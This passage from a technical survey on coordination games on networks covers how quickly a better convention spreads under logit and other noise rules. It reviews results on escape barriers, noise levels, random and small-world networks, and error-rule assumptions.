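Exact barriers are hard to compute, but it is often easy to find how the barrier grows with the size of the network. The growth can differ even between networks in which every agent has four neighbours. On a square grid with α = 1, the barrier out of all-B is 6 at any size. Montanari and Saberi prove that the barrier grows in proportion to the number of agents on a random regular network, which is chosen uniformly at random from all networks that give each agent the same number of links.

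A random regular network has few short loops, so a small connected group of A-players is usually a tree. If each agent has K neighbours, the next agent to join the group typically has one neighbour inside it and K − 1 outside. That agent gains 1 + α on its link to the group by switching to A and loses 1 on each of its other links, for a net loss of K − 2 − α.

If α is above K − 2, Φ rises as the group playing A grows, and A can spread from a single agent. If α is below K − 2, Φ keeps falling until the group is large enough to contain many loops. The group must include a fixed share of the population to reach that size, so the barrier is proportional to n. The 2008 version of Montanari and Saberi's theorem covers every α below K − 2.

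For K = 4 the condition is α < 2. A cluster on the grid also can grow only through mistakes when α < 2, but there a single mistake can add a whole row. On the random network, most of a new A-player's links lead away from the group.

It is therefore not enough for agents to have few neighbours for A to spread quickly, contrary to what Ellison's conclusion suggests. Agents on a random regular network lack neighbours who are linked to each other, directly or through a short loop.

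### Hubs

Montanari and Saberi prove the same linear growth, for small enough α, on two kinds of network with unequal degrees. One is a random network with a fixed list of degrees, all at least 3. The other is a preferential-attachment network, in which agents join one at a time and link to at least two existing agents, favouring those who already have many links, so the early arrivals become hubs.

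Their expansion lemma from the previous section doesn't quite cover hubs, because its bound subtracts h times the highest degree, which grows without limit in a preferential-attachment network. The argument still works if we measure expansion by links instead of agents. Suppose every group with up to half of all link-ends has a cut of at least c times its total degree. Then cut minus bias is at least (c − h) times the group's total degree, and the barrier is proportional to n whenever h < c. Mihail, Papadimitriou and Saberi had already proved this kind of expansion for preferential-attachment networks.

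Montanari and Saberi conclude that hubs slow the spread of an innovation, but this depends on summing payoffs over neighbours. With averaged payoffs, as on the star, a hub loses no more than anyone else by switching first, and its switch then makes A more attractive to all its neighbours.

### Small worlds

A small-world network adds long links to a grid. In Montanari and Saberi's version, each agent on a d-dimensional grid has links to its nearest neighbours and k extra links to agents chosen at random. The probability of choosing a particular agent at distance x is proportional to x⁻ʳ, so a larger r makes the extra links shorter on average.

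The number of agents at distance x grows like x^(d−1). If r is below d, there are enough distant agents to make up for the low probability of choosing each one, and a typical extra link spans a fixed fraction of the network. If r is above d, most extra links stay short however large the network is. On a ring of 1,000 agents, about 57% of the extra links are longer than 100 steps when r = 0.5, compared with about 0.5% when r = 2.

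When r < d, a compact group can't keep its extra links inside, so the network is an expander. The barrier is then proportional to n for small enough α.

When r ≥ d, large compact groups keep most of their links inside, and A can spread from a cluster roughly as it does on a grid. But a few small groups may resist A. With probability roughly exp(−c · s ln s), for some constant c, all the extra links of a cube of s agents stay inside it and form an expander, while no extra link arrives from elsewhere. A network of n agents has n/s separate cubes, so somewhere such a group exists with s of order ln n/ln ln n. The barrier is at least proportional to s, provided k is large enough compared with d and with A's advantage.

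This growth is extremely slow: ln n/ln ln n is 5.3 for a million agents and 6.8 for a billion. It disappears if only most agents have to switch, because the holdouts are a vanishing share of the population, and the lower bound on the barrier then becomes a constant. Montanari and Saberi's other results don't change, as long as the share allowed to stay with B is not too large. On an expander, the difficulty is in A's initial spread, so ignoring the last few agents makes no difference.

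Montanari and Saberi also simulated small worlds with 1,000 agents in one dimension and 2,500 in two. Each agent had three extra links of its own, and h was 0.5, so α was 2. They used β between 1.3 and 1.5 in one dimension and between 0.65 and 0.75 in two. In both cases the time to reach all-A rose steeply as r fell, especially around r = d.

The simulations support the claim that longer links slow A down, even with a large advantage and noise that is not tiny. They are weaker evidence for the growth rates, because each plot uses a single network size and so can't show how the time depends on n. The ln n/ln ln n bound also doesn't apply to these networks. It requires k − d − 5/2 to be at least h times the highest degree, but with k = 3, k − d − 5/2 is negative in both dimensions.

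### Why epidemics behave differently

Long links and hubs speed up spreading in epidemic models. The main difference from coordination games is how many adopters a person has to meet. In an epidemic, one contact can be enough, and contacts with healthy people do nothing to prevent infection, so a long link gives the disease a new place to start.

Each B-neighbour increases an agent's payoff from playing B. A long link from a cluster of A-players usually ends at an agent whose other neighbours all play B. One A-neighbour isn't enough to make that agent switch to A, and the link gives the A-player at the other end another B-neighbour.

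So the reversal comes from the threshold, and it disappears if one A-neighbour is enough to make a player switch to A. On a random regular network with K = 4 and α = 3, an A-player who converts a first neighbour can start a cascade that reaches everyone in about ln n revisions per agent. The same cascade takes about √n revisions per agent on a square grid, because the grid lacks the long links that speed up the cascade, as they do an epidemic.

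Montanari and Saberi warn that it may be misleading to assume that viruses, technologies and political beliefs all spread in the same "viral" way. Their model can agree or disagree with the epidemic prediction, depending on whether α is above or below K − 2. For an innovation that is useful even if only one friend has it, the epidemic prediction may well be better.

### How large the barrier is on random networks

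Proportional growth leaves open the constant of proportionality. A simple upper bound comes from switching agents to A in random order. On a network with m links, once a share x of agents has switched, about 2x(1 − x)m links are A–B and x²m are A–A. Φ has then fallen by

m[2x(1 − x) − αx²],

which is largest at x = 1/(2 + α), where it equals m/(2 + α). For large networks without dominant hubs, the barrier is therefore at most about m/(2 + α). The complete graph reaches this value, and so does the star, where a particular order of switching achieves it.

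For random regular networks, Dommers (2014), in *Metastability of the Ising model on random regular graphs at zero temperature*, proves matching bounds when K is large, A's advantage is very small, and the noise goes to zero with n fixed at a large value. In payoff units, the barrier is close to Kn/4, with an error of order √K per agent. Since m = Kn/2, Kn/4 equals m/2, the random-order value at α = 0.

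The lower bound relies on the fact that every path from all-B to all-A must pass through a profile where exactly half the agents play A. In a random split, half of the links run between the two halves. Earlier results of Béla Bollobás and Noga Alon show that even the split with the fewest such links has only about √K fewer per agent. Dommers also shows that no other profile is as hard to leave as all-B if K is at least 6, and expects the same for K of at least 3.

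The proof requires A's advantage α to be very small. For K = 4 and these constants, α must be below about 0.034. The same approach works for somewhat larger α but gives weaker bounds.

Dommers, den Hollander and colleagues (2016), in *Metastability for Glauber Dynamics on Random Graphs*, extend the result to the configuration model, which gives each agent a random number of link-ends, here at least three, and pairs the ends at random. The model includes power-law networks, which have hubs. The noise again goes to zero first. A's advantage here is a fixed amount per agent instead of growing with the agent's degree, so hubs have relatively less reason to prefer A than in the standard game.

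The upper bound comes from switching agents in order of increasing degree, so the hubs switch last. The lower bound comes from multiplying the probability that a group has few outside links by the number of possible groups. Both bounds are proportional to n, and their ratio tends to 1 as the average degree grows.

We can apply the same count to groups of any size in a random regular network with K = 4. This gives lower bounds for the standard game with larger values of α. The table compares these bounds with the grid for a million agents.

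| α | barrier on the grid | random network, at least | random network, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 24 | 140,000 | 950,000 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 18,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 | 6 | 300 | 670,000 |

The gap is wide, and at α = 1 the lower bound is only about 0.0003 per agent. For 10,000 agents, it guarantees a barrier of at least about 3, which is less than the 4 that the first agent loses by switching. So knowing that the barrier is proportional to n is of little use for a medium-sized sparse network unless A's advantage is small.

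Dommers and colleagues conjecture that the barrier per agent converges to a constant as n grows, but this is unproved. They show that if A's advantage is small enough, the mean escape time at low noise is a prefactor times exp(Γ/η), and the escape time divided by its mean has an exponential distribution. The prefactor and the barrier Γ depend on the particular network, and nobody has a formula for either.

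### Agents with different thresholds

People differ in how many of their neighbours must switch before they do. Dall'Asta studies logit agents on random regular networks with K = 4, where each agent's threshold is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The analysis uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics that treat the network around each agent as a tree. Dall'Asta checks the analysis with simulations that gradually raise β from 0 to above 10.

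When thresholds vary little, all-A is stochastically stable for μ below 0.5 and all-B for μ above 0.5, which is the risk-dominance rule applied to the average agent. Below 0.5, all-B remains metastable until μ falls to a lower critical value. With identical thresholds, this value coincides numerically with the point where one A-neighbour becomes enough for an agent to switch to A. For four neighbours, that point is a threshold of 1/4, or α = 2, which agrees with Montanari and Saberi's condition.

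Variation in thresholds makes all-B easier to leave. Under best response, a small seed can set off a cascade if K − 1 times the share of agents who need only one A-neighbour is above 1, a condition due to Duncan Watts. With σ = 0.1, this requires μ below about 0.29. At μ = 0.32, the cascade fails, but Dall'Asta finds a series of equilibria along which the potential rises as more agents play A. In simulations at this μ, logit agents escape from all-B even on large networks. At μ = 0.45, the potential falls in every direction away from all-B, so agents are trapped there.

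With identical agents, a threshold of 0.32 corresponds to α of about 1.1, and the barrier grows in proportion to n. A moderate spread of thresholds around the same average removes the trap. Because β increases gradually, these simulations are a good test of where the potential is highest, but they don't measure escape times at a given noise level.

### Dense random networks at fixed noise

The results so far on random networks apply when the noise vanishes before the network grows. Den Hollander and Jovanovski (2019), in *Glauber Dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi Random Graph*, instead fix the noise level and let n grow. Each pair of agents is linked with the same probability p, and each link has strength 1/n, so an agent's total payoff stays bounded as n grows.

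They prove that the mean escape time has the same exponent as on the complete graph with link strength p/n. With averaged payoffs, randomly deleting half the links of a well-mixed population therefore leaves the exponent per agent unchanged, at 0.084 for α = 1 and β = 4.

The exponent is exact, but the theorem allows an extra factor of up to a power of n in either direction. In this example with p = 1/2 and 1,000 agents, that factor could be as large as 10¹⁴, while the exponential is about 3 × 10³⁶. Bovier, Marello and Pulvirenti later showed that the factor doesn't grow with n, at least when A's advantage is small and the process starts from a suitable random profile.

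Random differences between agents matter more than random links. In the model of Bovier and colleagues, where noise is also fixed as n grows, random agent weights change the exponent by an amount of order √n.

A rough count of the random draws explains the difference. A random network involves about n² independent draws, each affecting a link of strength 1/n, so their combined effect on the exponent stays of order 1. Random weights involve only n draws, but each has an effect of order 1, so their combined effect varies by about √n. Bovier and colleagues describe their model as a first step towards networks in which the probability of a link depends on the product of two agents' weights, a common way to generate hubs. Jacquier reviews a related result for dense networks with unequal link probabilities, based on comparing the random network with one where every link strength equals its average.

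### Sparse random networks at fixed noise

The complete graph is a poor approximation when each agent has only a few neighbours. *Glauber Dynamics for Ising Models on Random Regular Graphs* (Can, van der Hofstad and Kumagai, 2019) bounds the mixing time on random regular networks at fixed noise as n grows. If the noise is below a critical level and A's advantage is small enough, the mixing time is at least exponential in n. If A's advantage is above a second threshold, which depends on the noise, the mixing time is at most of order n ln n single revisions, or ln n per agent.

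The second threshold has an explicit formula. For K = 4 and α = 1, the formula implies fast mixing whenever β is below about 1.90 (η above about 0.53). Can and colleagues don't know what happens between the two thresholds.

They can close the gap in a different model, where the network rearranges itself so quickly that agents respond only to its average. There the second threshold is exact, and mixing is exponentially slow everywhere below it. But the exponent stays bounded however low the noise is, because the network can split into two unconnected halves, one playing A and the other B, with a probability that doesn't depend on the noise.

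With averaged payoffs on a fixed network, the noise level of 0.53 becomes 0.13. A well-mixed population with α = 1 escapes quickly only if η is above about 0.32. So for η between 0.13 and 0.32, a sparse random network leaves all-B quickly, while a large well-mixed population stays there for a time exponential in n.

This is compatible with a barrier proportional to n, because the barrier leaves out the number of ways a cluster can grow. With summed payoffs, K = 4 and α = 1, each agent who joins a tree-like cluster lowers Φ by 1, which makes any particular cluster exp(β) times less likely. But each extra member multiplies the number of possible clusters around a given agent by about 27/4. When β is below ln(27/4) ≈ 1.91, the number of clusters grows faster than the probability of each one falls. This rough estimate of the threshold is close to the 1.90 from the exact formula.

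## Fast escape at moderate noise on any network

At low noise, a few long links can make a short escape time exponential. Kreindler and Young prove that with enough noise and a large enough advantage for A, every network leaves all-B within a bounded number of revisions per agent, and the bound does not depend on the network's size or shape.

Their agents average payoffs, so an agent whose neighbours include a share x of A-players picks A with probability

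f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(β[1 − (2 + α)x])).

The S-shaped curve f is the same as in the well-mixed population. The initial error rate is its value at zero, ε = f(0) = 1/(1 + exp(β)), so ε = 5% means β ≈ 2.94. The process starts with everyone playing B, and the escape time is the time until half the population plays A. Unlike in a well-mixed population, agents on a network see different shares of A among their neighbors, and there are far too many possible arrangements of A and B to track.

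### The proof

Kreindler and Young track x̃, the share of all link-ends that belong to A-players. If everyone has the same degree, this is the share of agents playing A. Otherwise, an agent with ten neighbours counts ten times as much as an agent with one.

Summing the number of A-neighbours over all agents counts each A-player once for each of its links. So x̃ is also the average share of A-players among agents' neighbours, again weighted by degree.

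When agent i revises, its probability of playing A becomes f(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the share of its neighbours playing A. With N agents, the next revision therefore changes x̃ on average by

(1/N) × [average of f(xᵢ) − x̃].

The network affects this expression only through the spread of the shares xᵢ, whose average must be x̃. The lower convex envelope of f, which is the largest convex function that never exceeds f, gives a bound for the worst case. It follows f up to some point t, then runs straight to the right-hand end of the graph. By Jensen's inequality, the average of f(xᵢ) is at least the envelope's value at x̃, however the xᵢ are spread.

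Now let μ be the height of the string above 1/2 at the midpoint:

μ = f_min(1/2) − 1/2,

where f_min is the string. The gap f_min(x) − x is a convex function that is negative at x = 1. If it is positive at the midpoint, it must be falling there, so it is at least μ everywhere to the left. Until half the link-ends belong to A-players, each revision therefore raises x̃ by at least μ/N on average, or μ per revision per agent.

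The last step turns an average speed into a bound on the mean time. If T is the time in revisions per agent at which x̃ first reaches 1/2, the optional stopping theorem for random processes with an upward drift gives

μ · E[T] ≤ E[x̃ at time T] ≤ 1,

and so E[T] ≤ 1/μ. The right-hand side has to be 1 instead of 1/2 because a single hub may hold a large share of the links, and x̃ can jump well past the target when it switches.

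On a regular network, no single switch can overshoot by much. The drift is also stronger early on, at least 2μ(1 − x̃). Integrating with this drift from 0 to 1/2 gives a bound of about ln 2/(2μ) = 0.35/μ for large networks. Kreindler and Young prove a bound of 0.42/μ for any regular network with at least three agents.

### One value of μ by hand

Take ε = 5% and α = 2. Then exp(β) = 19 and f(x) = 1/(1 + 19^(1 − 4x)), which rises from 0.05 at x = 0 to 0.99985 at x = 1. A straight line from the right-hand end to the point of the curve at t passes the midpoint at height

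[f(t)/2 + f(1)(1/2 − t)]/(1 − t).

This is 0.525 at t = 0 and t = 0.1, and 0.519 at t = 0.05. The lowest value is 0.5192, at t ≈ 0.053, so μ ≈ 0.0192 and the mean wait is at most 52 revisions per agent on any network. Kreindler and Young give 55 for this case.

The same calculation for other values of α, still at ε = 5%, gives:

| α | μ | bound for any network, 1/μ | bound for regular networks, 0.42/μ |
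|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.0007 | 1,500 | 630 |
| 1 | 0.0055 | 180 | 76 |
| 1.5 | 0.0145 | 69 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.0192 | 52 | 22 |
| 3 | 0.0234 | 43 | 18 |

The main result in Kreindler and Young's abstract is that the wait is less than 80 revisions if the error rate is at least 5% and α is at least 1.5. They also describe a communication technology twice as good as the old one (α = 1), whose users review their choice once a week and initially err one time in ten. In this example, 1/μ is 27 weeks, which is consistent with their prediction that the technology spreads widely in less than seven months.

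### How good the bound is

Kreindler and Young show that μ is positive whenever the error rate is at least 5% and α exceeds 0.83. "Fast" means only that the wait doesn't grow with the size of the network. This definition doesn't rule out a wait of more than a thousand revisions per agent, as the first row of the table shows.

The threshold can't be lowered much. A large well-mixed population with ε = 5% stays near all-B for an exponentially long time if α is below about 0.74. Since the theorem covers the complete graph, no threshold for all networks could be lower than that. With α fixed at 1, the proof works for β up to about 3.09, while the well-mixed population escapes quickly for β up to 3.11. The well-mixed population is therefore close to the worst case for the threshold.

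The bounds on escape times are much looser. At ε = 5% and α = 2, a large well-mixed population reaches a majority for A in about five revisions per agent, while the bound for regular networks is 22. In the worst case that the proof allows at the midpoint, about 53% of agents see almost no A-players and the rest see only A-players. The bound would be accurate only if a real network stayed close to the worst arrangement all the way from all-B to the midpoint.

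The bound is also always above 2/ε, however large α is. The points (0, ε) and (1, f(1)) are both on the curve, so the string can't be higher than the straight line between them. At the midpoint that line's height is (ε + f(1))/2, which is less than (1 + ε)/2. So μ is below ε/2, and 1/μ is above 2/ε. This means the bound is more than 40 revisions per agent at ε = 5%, and more than 200 at ε = 1%.

This floor comes from the method, and escape on some networks is much faster. On a long ring with α = 1 and ε = 1%, the argument with many rows gives about 12 revisions per agent until half the agents play A. As errors become rarer, the floor rises like 1/ε, but the wait on a long ring rises only like 1/√ε. Kreindler and Young accept that escape can be faster than their bound on networks with local clusters. They recommend the bound for networks that aren't known exactly or that keep changing.

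### When degrees are limited

Agents with few neighbours can see only a few different shares, so the string has to pass under only those points of the curve, which lowers the threshold. When no agent has more than D neighbours, α > D − 2 is enough at every noise level, as Young had already shown. Under this condition, one A-neighbour makes A at least as good as B, so all the points except the first are at 1/2 or higher.

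With four neighbours each, the point that matters is x = 1/4. When α is not too small, the condition for a fast escape is approximately f(1/4) > 1/4, or

β(2 − α) < 4 ln 3 ≈ 4.4.

For α = 1, this means η must be above about 0.23, whereas the bound for all networks requires η above 0.32. It covers both the square grid and the random regular network.

Knowing the degree distribution can also give a lower threshold. Kreindler and Young calculated the threshold for a power-law distribution with degrees from 5 to 5,000. At low noise, it is well below the threshold that holds for all networks.

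### One-way and changing links

Kreindler and Young assume that attention is mutual, but people often follow others who don't follow them back. Their target also counts links instead of people, which is a problem on irregular networks. The hub of a star holds half of all link-ends, so the measured waiting time ends as soon as the hub switches, even if every leaf still plays B.

*The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) removes both restrictions. Agent i gives weight Pᵢⱼ to agent j, and these weights needn't be mutual and may change over time. The target is a share q of the agents, each counted once.

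Their bound uses the straight part of the string. Let L be the line that passes through the right-hand end of the response curve, stays on or below the curve, and is as high as possible at x = 0. Let p be the point where it crosses the diagonal. If L(0) > 0 and q < p, the mean time until a share q plays A is at most

(7.2/L(0)) × [1 + ln(p/(p − q))]

revisions per agent. For ε = 5% and α = 2, L(0) is 0.0385 and p is 0.996, so the bound for reaching half the agents is about 320. That is six times Kreindler and Young's figure, and Arieli and colleagues say themselves that the older bound is lower unless q is very close to p. What they gain is generality.

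The proof replaces the curve with the line L, which can only slow the spread of A. Agents who respond linearly behave as if they were mostly copying others. In the example, a revising agent chooses independently of the others with probability 3.9%, in which case it picks A 99.6% of the time. Otherwise it copies an agent it pays attention to, chosen at random according to the weights. Every agent's action therefore traces back through a chain of copies to either an independent choice or an agent's initial B.

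The probability that an agent's action traces back to a coin toss doesn't depend on the network, since every revision has the same chance of being a toss. After 60 revisions per agent, it is about 90%. The network determines only how many agents' actions trace back to each toss. If most trace back to the same one, a single unlucky toss could leave nearly everyone on B. Arieli and colleagues handle this with an inequality of Uriel Feige's, which implies that a weighted sum of such tosses reaches its mean with probability at least 0.14p, whatever the weights. If the sum falls short, they repeat the argument, and the expected number of attempts produces the factor of 7.2.

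They also allow several innovations to compete. They replace f(x) with the lowest probability of choosing the best technology when a share x of neighbours already use it. Under logit noise, this probability is lowest when all the other neighbours use the second-best technology, so the problem again has only two actions.

Escape can be fast even when the response curve dips below the diagonal. On a star, the hub switches within about 1/ε revisions per agent and the leaves follow, whatever the shape of the curve. A network made of many separate small groups also escapes in a time that doesn't depend on the number of groups. But Arieli and colleagues prove that on regular networks where everyone has many neighbours, a dip makes the escape time grow exponentially with the degree.

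### Reaching quickly and leaving slowly

Reaching an A majority quickly is of little use if A soon loses it again. Ellison and colleagues therefore call convergence fast only if the process reaches a set of states quickly and leaves it slowly. They test both conditions with a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the process still has to go to reach the set.

The first half generalises their argument for well-mixed populations. If V is never negative and, outside the target set, each revision lowers it by at least c/N on average, then the mean time to reach the set is at most V(start)/c revisions per agent. Kreindler and Young's theorem fits this pattern with V = 1 − x̃, which starts at 1 and falls at rate μ. Ellison and colleagues' proof for the ring, described earlier, also fits it, with a more complicated V.

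For the second half, V needs to fall on average only in a region just outside the set, but each revision must move the process by at most a fixed multiple of 1/N. To get far from the set, the process must then take many steps against the drift, which takes a time exponential in N. On a regular network with μ > 0, both conditions hold at the halfway mark. So once A has a majority, its share of the population stays close to half or higher for a time exponential in N.

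The star fails the second condition, because a single revision by the hub changes x̃ by one half. Arieli and colleagues show that a star loses its majority for A within a bounded time, however many leaves it has. At ε = 5% and α = 2, a hub surrounded by A-players chooses B by mistake once in 6,860 revisions on average, and the leaves then start to switch back to B.

Ellison and colleagues also apply the test to a kind of small-world network. Agents sit on a circle, and each revising agent looks at its two neighbours and at two agents drawn afresh from the whole population. With α = 1, A is the best response if at least two of these four play A. Without noise, a small cluster of A-players shrinks from its ends, because the agent at the end usually sees only one other A-player. Ellison's coupling argument needs a stable cluster, so it fails here, and the mean-field equation can't represent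 positions on the circle.

The Lyapunov function here is the share of agents playing B. The worst case is that A-players are all isolated when they are few and all in one block when they are many. In both cases, the share of A-players rises on average if each agent errs with a fixed probability ε above 6.5%. The population then quickly reaches a state where the share playing A exceeds 1 − 1.5ε, which is about 90% when ε is 6.5%.

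### Why random networks can be both slow and fast

Montanari and Saberi prove that, on a random network in which every agent has four neighbours and α = 1, the escape time grows exponentially with the number of agents. This is consistent with Kreindler and Young's method, which bounds the escape time on the same network by a constant for any number of agents if η is above about 0.23.

The main difference is that Montanari and Saberi let η go to zero on a given network, while Kreindler and Young keep it fixed. Kreindler and Young point this out in their earlier paper on well-mixed populations. They add that vanishing noise makes the wait very long even on the networks Montanari and Saberi call fast, because when errors are extremely rare, even one agent with only B-neighbours takes extremely long to switch.

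Lower noise also raises the advantage α needed for a fast escape. A bound that covers every network requires α above about 0.8 at ε = 5% and above about 6 at ε = 1%, and this threshold grows without limit as ε goes to zero. If each agent has four neighbours, the threshold rises only to 2. Montanari and Saberi find a barrier proportional to n on random regular networks when α is below K − 2, where K is the number of neighbours, so the two approaches give the same threshold at vanishing noise.

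Payoffs also differ in whether they are averaged or summed over neighbours. When every player has four neighbours, averaged payoffs at η = 0.23 correspond to summed payoffs at η = 0.91. With summed payoffs, however, no bound on escape time can hold for all networks at a fixed η, because escape takes longer and longer as complete graphs grow.

The right version depends on where the noise comes from. Kreindler and Young assume that one random shock affects all of an agent's interactions in a period, so its total effect grows in proportion to the number of neighbours. A bad day at work might have this effect. In the summed model, the total shock is the same size for everyone, as it would be for a slip of the finger when choosing. If each link had its own independent shock, the total would grow in proportion to the square root of the number of neighbours, which is between the two.

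The last difference is that Montanari and Saberi measure the time until everyone plays A, which at fixed noise is exponentially long on any large network. But this can't explain the whole disagreement, because their barrier on a random regular network is still proportional to n when only a large share of the agents has to switch.

### The price of speed

The noise that gets a population out of all-B also keeps it from settling exactly on all-A. The table shows both effects for α = 1.

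| initial error rate ε | bound on the wait, any network | long-run share on A, large well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 27 | 98.7% |
| 20% | 14 | 92% |
| 30% | 14 | 74% |

Raising the noise from 5% to 10% shortens the guaranteed wait by a factor of almost seven and lowers coordination by one percentage point. Above 20%, more noise reduces coordination without shortening the wait any further.

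The noise does little harm at first because errors are much rarer at all-A than at all-B. If the odds of an error at all-B are r to 1, the odds at all-A are r^(1 + α) to 1. A large advantage therefore makes escape possible at lower noise and also makes players follow the new convention more closely.

Exact consensus requires a higher β, which grows with the logarithm of the population. For 1,000 agents to spend 95% of their time at exactly all-A, with α = 1 and equal degrees, β must be at least 4.9. That is far above 3.09, the largest β at which Kreindler and Young's bound covers every network. With α = 2, fast escape and exact consensus are compatible. At β = 3.4, a regular network of 1,000 agents reaches a majority for A within about 82 revisions per agent and spends about 96% of its time at exactly all-A in the long run.

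Populations can get the randomness they need from chance meetings as well as from mistakes. In another of Ellison and colleagues' models, agents meet at random and choose a best reply to a weighted record of their recent opponents' actions. If each meeting counts two thirds as much as the one after it, and α is above 1, then any positive error rate ε gives fast convergence to a share of more than 1 − 1.2ε on A. A spreads mostly through chance differences in whom agents have met, so errors can be rare. Some errors are still needed because nobody can meet an A player when everyone plays B, and convergence still takes longer as ε falls.

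## Other error rules and simultaneous revision

Most of the escape times so far assume logit errors and one revision at a time. Neither assumption is obviously right, and the error rule can decide which equilibrium is stochastically stable. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, prove that if mistake rates can differ between states, suitable small rates make any strict equilibrium stochastically stable. (An equilibrium is strict if each player's action is the only best reply.)

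In their example, two players earn 6 each if both choose A and 8 each if both choose B. In a mismatch, the A player gets 4 and the B player gets 0. A is risk-dominant, and the game reduces to the standard game with α = 1/2. In a large well-mixed population, leaving all-A takes mistakes by 60% of the agents, while leaving all-B takes mistakes by 40%. So with the same mistake rate ε everywhere, all-A is stochastically stable.

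If agents in B's basin make mistakes at the lower rate εᵃ, where a > 1, the probability of leaving all-B is of order ε^(0.4an), compared with ε^(0.6n) for leaving all-A. All-B therefore becomes the long-run outcome when a > 3/2. In the standard game, the cut-off is 1 + α.

Bergin and Lipman choose these rates because people at all-A might experiment in the hope of getting from 6 to 8, while people at all-B already earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, and have no obvious reason to experiment.

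The reversal requires the two rates to vanish at different speeds. If mistakes are rarer in B's basin by a constant factor, such as ten, all-A is still stochastically stable. But the factor can matter a great deal at positive noise. With 100 agents and a factor of ten, all-A is more likely than all-B only when ε is below about 1%.

### Errors that depend on payoff losses

Bergin and Lipman conclude that a theory of equilibrium selection needs a model of why people make mistakes. The logit rule is one such model, and it favours A in their example. The first agent to leave all-B loses 4, while the first to leave all-A loses 6, so mistakes are rarer at all-A. A logit agent responds to these losses, not to the 8 that everyone earns at all-B.

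Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, let players choose their own mistake rates by weighing payoff losses against control costs. Players then make fewer mistakes in the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result holds because players consider payoff losses when choosing their mistake rates, not because of control costs. The disagreement with Bergin and Lipman is therefore about whether people experiment less when they are doing well or when experimenting would lose them more payoff.

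Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, identifies a symmetry condition on the noise under which a well-mixed population still selects the risk-dominant action. Let Δ be the payoff advantage of A, and suppose the log-odds of choosing A are g(Δ)/η, where g is nondecreasing and g(0) = 0. Logit choice has g(Δ) = Δ. Blume calls the noise skew-symmetric if g(−Δ) = −g(Δ), which means that choice probabilities depend only on payoff differences, not on the actions' names.

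With averaged payoffs, Δ rises in a straight line from −1 at all-B to 1 + α at all-A. For large n, the log-odds of all-A against all-B in the long run are approximately

(n/η) × [1/(2 + α)] × ∫ g(Δ) dΔ, taken from −1 to 1 + α.

Under skew-symmetry, the integral from −1 to 1 is zero and the remaining part, from 1 to 1 + α, is positive, so all-A is stochastically stable. Blume also proves the converse: if g isn't skew-symmetric, the risk-dominated equilibrium is stochastically stable in some coordination game.

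The asymmetry may have to be large to matter in a given game. Suppose agents use the logit rule but are more careful when B is the best reply, so that every payoff loss counts κ times as much in that case. All-B is selected only if κ is above (1 + α)². In Bergin and Lipman's example, this threshold is 2.25, compared with 1.5 under their own error rule.

Blume also considers agents with hidden payoff shocks that shrink as η falls. The risk-dominant equilibrium is still selected in large populations if shocks of every size are possible and neither tail of the distribution becomes negligible compared with the other. If the shocks to the two actions are independent draws from the same distribution, their difference is symmetric, so the second condition holds.

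The thickness of the shock distribution's tails determines how the probability of a mistake depends on the payoff loss. Extreme-value shocks give the logit rule. If the tails follow a power law, a mistake that loses d has a probability of order (η/d)ᵏ for some k. As η goes to zero, all mistakes become rare at the same rate because d contributes only a constant factor, so in the limit they act like uniform mutations.

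### Checking one agent at a time

Blume's theorem covers well-mixed populations. *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton 2018) extends the argument to any network, using a theorem by Marcin Peski. The condition compares two profiles where everyone who plays B in the first plays A in the second. An agent's choice rule is asymmetric towards A if switching from A to B in the first profile has at least as high a transition cost as switching from B to A in the second. If every agent's rule is asymmetric towards A, then all-A is stochastically stable.

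To check this condition for the standard game with averaged payoffs, suppose an agent and a share x of its neighbours play A. The agent loses (2 + α)x − 1 by switching to B. If everybody's action is reversed, the agent loses (2 + α)x − 1 − α by switching from B to A, which is α less. This loss falls further if more neighbours play A. The condition therefore holds for any rule under which a larger payoff loss never makes a mistake easier.

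Uniform mistakes, logit and probit all qualify. Agents can follow different rules, and one agent can alternate between rules. If everyone follows the same rule, we need to check only one representative agent. The result also covers averaged payoffs on irregular networks, where the Gibbs formula doesn't apply. All-A is stochastically stable there too, though it need not be the only such profile. On the star under uniform mistakes, all-B was also stochastically stable.

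Newton needs stronger conditions for agents who imitate successful players, or who switch when their own payoff is low. For these agents, A must give at least as high a payoff as B both when players match and when they don't. The standard game meets this requirement, but Bergin and Lipman's game doesn't, because matching on A gives a payoff of 6 and matching on B gives 8. We therefore can't first reduce a game to the standard one when the rule depends on the level of payoffs.

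In Ille's *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, the potential loss determines both how often agents err and how many past plays they sample. The prediction is the same as under uniform errors in symmetric games, but can differ when two kinds of player with different payoffs interact.

### One escape under three error rules

Error rules that select the same equilibrium can give very different escape times. In a well-mixed population of 100 agents with α = 1 and averaged payoffs, the loss from switching to A falls linearly from 1 to zero over the first 33 switches. The probit rule in this example has normal payoff shocks with variance η.

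| error rule | cost of a mistake that loses d | leaving all-B | leaving all-A | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 1 | 33 | 66 | 2.0 |
| logit | d | 17 | 67 | 3.9 |
| probit | d²/4 | 2.9 | 22.5 | 7.8 |

In a large population, the ratios are 1 + α, (1 + α)² and (1 + α)³.

η measures something different under each rule, so the low probit figures don't mean that escape is easy. To compare the rules, we can set the noise so that the first mistake at all-B has the same small probability ε under all three. At low noise, the wait to leave all-B then grows like 1/ε³³ under uniform mistakes, 1/ε¹⁷ under logit and 1/ε¹¹·⁵ under probit. For leaving all-A, the exponents are 66, 67 and 90, in the same order. Compared with logit, probit therefore makes the inferior convention shorter-lived and the superior one longer-lived. As A spreads, the payoff loss from the next switch shrinks, and the square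 of that loss, which determines the probability of a mistake under probit, shrinks faster.

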